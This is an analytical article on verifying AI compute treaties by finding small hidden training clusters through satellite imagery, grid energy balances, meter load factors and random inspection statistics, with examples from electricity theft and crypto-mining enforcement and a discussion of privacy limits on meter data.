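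Koopmanschap and Barten derive a rough limit from chip sales instead. They count 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner, and expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. To reduce that number much further, a verifier has to be able to find small sites.

### How the signal fades with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, using a round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

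| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The largest of these sites looks unusual from above because it has more cooling than most buildings its size. It fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The smallest site fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and nothing about its exterior suggests a data center.

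Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for a cutoff near 10 megawatts is a satellite-image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are very little evidence, since a classifier that detected half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the cutoff could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that it doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. They also don't rule out that an operator could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

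Electricity records have a similar problem, because aluminum smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw 10 megawatts day and night. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing in the load of a 100-kilowatt cluster to distinguish it from an ordinary business. Parshall, who examines even smaller sites, disagrees.

### A 16-chip site on the power grid

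Parshall starts from a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that could go unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds between 30 and 110 percent, and Parshall's middle value of 60 percent brings the total to about 26 kilowatts. An average US household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses as much power as about 20 homes.

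He thinks a private house is a very unlikely location. The transformer on the pole outside, which may serve several homes, is typically rated at 25 to 50 kilovolt-amperes, so the chips would take half of its capacity or more. The house would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year.

A business is a more plausible site. Most businesses get their power from a feeder, a line that runs from a local substation and typically carries about 6 megawatts. The United States has roughly 200,000 feeders, each with three wires, or phases, that share the load. A 26-kilowatt site on one phase adds about 1 percent to that phase's peak load.

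Most feeders have a protective relay at the head that measures the current so it can cut the power in a fault. Parshall estimates the relay's error at 6 to 18 kilowatts. That is large for measuring a 26-kilowatt load, but a steady error cancels when an analyst looks only for changes, such as the jump in load when a site switches on. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.2 kilovolt-amperes, or 0.02 percent of the load, but nobody has published the same test for a feeder relay.

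In practice, other customers' equipment is a bigger obstacle to detection than the sensor. On a Caltech line carrying about 1 megawatt, ordinary load jumped by 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, so a single 26-kilowatt step would be hard to pick out during the day. At night, the largest ordinary jumps were 18 to 20 kilowatts, so the step would be just large enough to stand out. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it would not stand out even at night.

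An energy balance removes much of this background. An analyst takes the reading at one point on the grid and subtracts the readings of all the meters below it, so the metered load cancels:

remainder = upstream reading − sum of downstream readings

The remainder consists of line losses, measurement error and any load without a meter. In Parshall's trial at Caltech, it typically varied by only 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts. A 26-kilowatt step was five to seven times as large as that variation, even by day, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as the biggest change on a typical day. Detecting such a step would be harder on a utility feeder, which may have 1,300 customer meters that report every 15 minutes or every hour, on slightly different clocks.

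The method also cannot detect a metered site, because its electricity use adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. An unmetered site that was already running when monitoring began is hard to tell apart from ordinary losses until it stops or restarts.

Parshall also looked for the regular rise and fall of power during training. He added power traces from real training jobs to the campus recordings. When the whole site was on one phase, a detector found the pattern in nearly every hour. When the load was spread evenly over three phases, the detector usually could not find the pattern above the building level. False alarms rule out a national search with this detector for now. At its target of one false alarm per feeder per day, 200,000 feeders would produce about 6 million a month.

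### Sites with their own meter

A site with its own meter is much easier to find, because the verifier can check that customer's load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5. AI training runs around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1. About 85 percent of US commercial meters already record energy every 15 minutes or every hour, which is frequent enough for this test.

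Inspectors can narrow the search by checking how much power a building uses on average and how steady its load is. According to a federal survey, only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Among 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six (0.8 percent) had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that rate held for the roughly 492,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 ordinary buildings to visit and rule out.

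The same survey undercuts Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that a 100-kilowatt load would blend in with millions of mid-size businesses. If fewer than a million commercial buildings average 25 kilowatts, there can't be millions averaging 100, and most of those that do don't have a flat load. Parshall's 0.8 percent is also uncertain, because the 796 buildings are mostly universities and public buildings and may include few of the cold stores and telephone exchanges that Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind. All 796 also use at least twice as much power as a 16-chip site, so they don't show how common flat loads are among buildings averaging 25 to 50 kilowatts.

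An operator could lower the load factor by running the chips half the time, but would need twice as many chips, and probably twice as many sites, to do the same work.

### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

If the chips share a meter with a factory or a hospital, the host's own load can hide theirs. Parshall uses grid data to count the places where such a site could be, then calculates how many of them inspectors would have to visit. He doesn't claim that the data can find the sites themselves.

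His rule is that a host must use at least five times as much power as the chips. A host for 16 chips therefore needs an average load of at least 128 kilowatts, and about 235,000 US sites qualify. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take two years on about 2,100 H100s spread across 131 such sites.

The inspectors choose hosts at random and don't repeat a visit until they have been through the whole list. The number of visits they need is:

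k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

- k is the number of inspections over the whole two years.
- N is the number of possible hosts.
- S is the number of hidden sites in the run.
- g is the desired chance of finding at least one of them.
- d is the chance that an inspector who visits the right host finds the chips.

Suppose there are 235,000 hosts, 131 of them with hidden sites, and inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit it. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they have to visit a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/131) of the hosts, or 2.26 percent. That is about 5,300 hosts in two years, or 2,650 a year. Any one hidden site has a 97.7 percent chance of escaping a visit, but the chance that all 131 escape is only 5 percent. The result doesn't depend on which hosts the operator prefers, because the inspectors choose at random.

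The calculation also gives the verifier something close to an upper bound. If 5,300 random visits find no such sites, the verifier can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 131 exist, holding fewer than about 2,100 H100s in total. That is far below the million chips that sales records might leave unaccounted for, though the bound covers only sites of this kind.

Parshall repeats the calculation for larger and smaller runs. Each cell gives the inspections needed per year, with the number of hidden sites in brackets:

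| Training run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site | Site size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Large runs are easy to catch because they need so many sites. Few hosts can hide a large site, so large sites are also easy to catch. With cooling, 2,048 chips draw 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand US customers use enough power to mask that load.

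Random inspection is least effective against small training runs. The draft treaty that Parshall set out to test has a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which Parshall's table doesn't cover. Rahman finds that two sites of 16 H100s would be enough for a run of that size. With two hidden sites, the formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year, three times as many as OSHA conducts. Random inspection could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations on dispersed training, but probably not the treaty's limit.

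The two-year window is an estimate of how long a run is worth continuing before newer chips and methods overtake it, assuming that a treaty slows progress. At today's pace, the window would be about four and a half months. Inspectors would have less time, but the operator would need more than five times as many sites, so the two effects would nearly cancel. Inspectors would still need to make about 2,600 visits a year for a run of 10²⁶.

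The 95 percent goal is a political choice. In Parshall's model, an operator who weighs gain against penalty is deterred only if:

chance of being caught ≥ gain / (gain + penalty)

A 95 percent chance of being caught deters an operator whose gain is up to 19 times the penalty, and a 99 percent chance raises that limit to 99 times. When the site size is unknown, catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 6,748 inspections a year for a 95 percent chance and 9,780 for a 99 percent chance.

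### Testing the assumptions

The figure of 2,650 assumes that an inspector who visits the right host always finds the chips. If inspectors miss them on half of those visits, the figure doubles to about 5,300. The increase is proportionally larger for a run on a single site, because the inspectors have to go through the entire list several times. For one site of 2,048 chips, the figure rises from 329 a year to 1,525. Even that may be too low, since a second inspector may miss the chips for the same reason as the first.

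It also assumes that the verifier notices every hidden site using more than a fifth as much power as its host. Parshall tested this with a simple rule that flags any customer whose monthly energy use rises by at least 20 percent and stays up for six months. When he added the load of a hidden site to real meter records, the rule missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites above that one-fifth threshold. Their hosts then have to go back on the list for random visits, which nearly doubles the number of inspections. If inspectors also miss half the hidden sites they visit, the total is about 10,000 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁶ on 16-chip sites.

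False alarms could add more work than that. With no hidden load added, the rule flagged 17 of the 804 meters in the test. At the same rate, it would flag about 26,000 of the roughly 1.22 million US accounts that average at least as much power as a 16-chip site. Those visits would be in addition to the random ones. Parshall also tried requiring the load factor to rise, which cut the false alarms from 17 to four but missed about half of the hidden sites that the simpler rule had caught. Improving the screening would therefore save far more work than improving the random sampling.

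The number of hidden sites is uncertain too. Parshall's 131 comes from a modified version of Rahman's simulator, with one-gigabit connections and no limit on memory. With the draft treaty's memory limit, the number is 298. Rahman's own estimate for 10²⁶ operations is 4,706 sites with 100-megabit connections. All three estimates extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. More sites make the inspectors' job easier (4,706 would require only about 75 inspections a year), so 131 is the most cautious estimate.

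More efficient chips would increase the number of inspections needed. Parshall estimates that 16 H100-equivalents of newer, liquid-cooled hardware would draw about 15 kilowatts instead of 26. Customers that draw an average of only 75 kilowatts could then serve as hosts, and the number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of hosts.

The count of 235,000 hosts covers only the United States, and a verifier in another country would need comparable statistics, which may not exist. The commercial share comes from a 2018 survey, which predates most of the data-center boom. The manufacturing share is an estimate, because Parshall modeled manufacturers' electricity use from the number of employees and industry averages.

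Finally, Parshall leaves out sites with their own generators and assumes that the verifier can trust the grid data. That assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for private companies on its own territory, but not when the government itself is the suspect and may control the utility's records.

### What utilities have found

Utilities have looked for hidden loads of this size for years, mostly to catch electricity theft. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by 2011, an average of 97 megawatts. Parshall estimates from police records of lamps in seized operations that each site had 20 to 32 kilowatts of lighting, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites. Including fans and cooling would raise the load per site and reduce the number of sites to between 1,200 and 1,700.

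The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and says they cut the theft by more than 80 percent, though an opposition politician disputed that figure at the time. It also built an energy balance for its feeders from about 9,100 measurement points, mostly devices already on the grid. Parshall mentions the balance as evidence that hidden loads can be found from the grid side. But his appendix shows that theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro didn't introduce feeder balancing until its 2016 fiscal year. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the customers' meters and from simpler analysis of meters and transformers.

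Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI clusters more closely, since they are racks of chips that run day and night. Officials have found them in several ways:

- In Chelan County, Washington, a utility whose methods included watching for sustained spikes in household use had identified 28 unauthorized operations by March 2018 and shut down 19.
- In Malaysia, the national utility uncovered 14,489 premises between 2020 and 2025 by tracking spikes in demand and checking meters for tampering.
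- In Dagestan, Russia, engineers cut the internet in two villages without warning and watched the load fall by 3.2 megawatts, about the draw of 900 mining machines.
- In Jiangsu, China, the authorities traced 4,502 internet addresses from their traffic to mining networks, without using grid data.

These searches missed much of the mining. Iran's state grid company reported 240,000 seized machines over three years, while one of its officials estimated that 700,000 were still running. China banned mining in 2021, yet it soon accounted for 22 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, according to University of Cambridge data.

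Spreading a training run over many sites gives a verifier more chances to find one, and Rahman notes that one site can provide evidence that exposes the rest of the network. If a search had a one in four chance of catching each site, a run on 131 sites would almost certainly have at least one found, while a run on two sites would escape 56 percent of the time. But some training methods can continue after losing a few sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time. Anyone who installs or repairs the machines could also report them.

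The 2,650 inspections in Parshall's example look feasible by the standards of the electricity industry. The Spanish utility Endesa carried out about 428,000 fraud inspections in 2024, roughly 160 times as many, and found 71,000 cases, a success rate of 17 percent. However, checking a meter is presumably much quicker than searching a factory for two servers.

Almost all of these cases involved stolen power or a business running on a household tariff, so the utility was losing money and had its own reason to look. It would have no such reason to look for an AI site that paid its bills, so someone would have to order the search, and the law may not allow that.

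### Privacy limits on meter data

For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District in California searched its customers' electricity records for signs of cannabis growing and passed the results to the police. According to the digital-rights group EFF, which represented people suing over the program, the searches covered all 650,000 customers and produced more than 33,000 tips. Parshall, citing press reports on the court filings, says the utility lowered its threshold from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower threshold averages 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site draws.

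A state court has since ruled the program illegal. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high electricity use. The program shows that a utility can easily screen every customer, but not that the screening was accurate.

The court found that the utility had violated a state law protecting customers' usage data. The law makes an exception for ongoing investigations, but the judge held that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, without any report of a crime, didn't qualify. EFF concludes that California's public utilities can't give police customers' data unless there is evidence to suspect a particular crime. Screening every business for a high load factor would also begin without such evidence.

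The ruling leaves some room for a treaty. The judge dismissed a separate claim that the searches violated the state constitution, so the obstacle in this case was a statute, which legislators can change. Parshall adds that US constitutional protection against searches is weaker for businesses than for homes, and that inspectors can sometimes get administrative warrants for business premises. Since he considers homes very unlikely locations for the chips, a verifier could leave household meters out of the search. Feeder sensors would intrude less because each one records the combined load of many customers, but that also makes it harder to single out one site.
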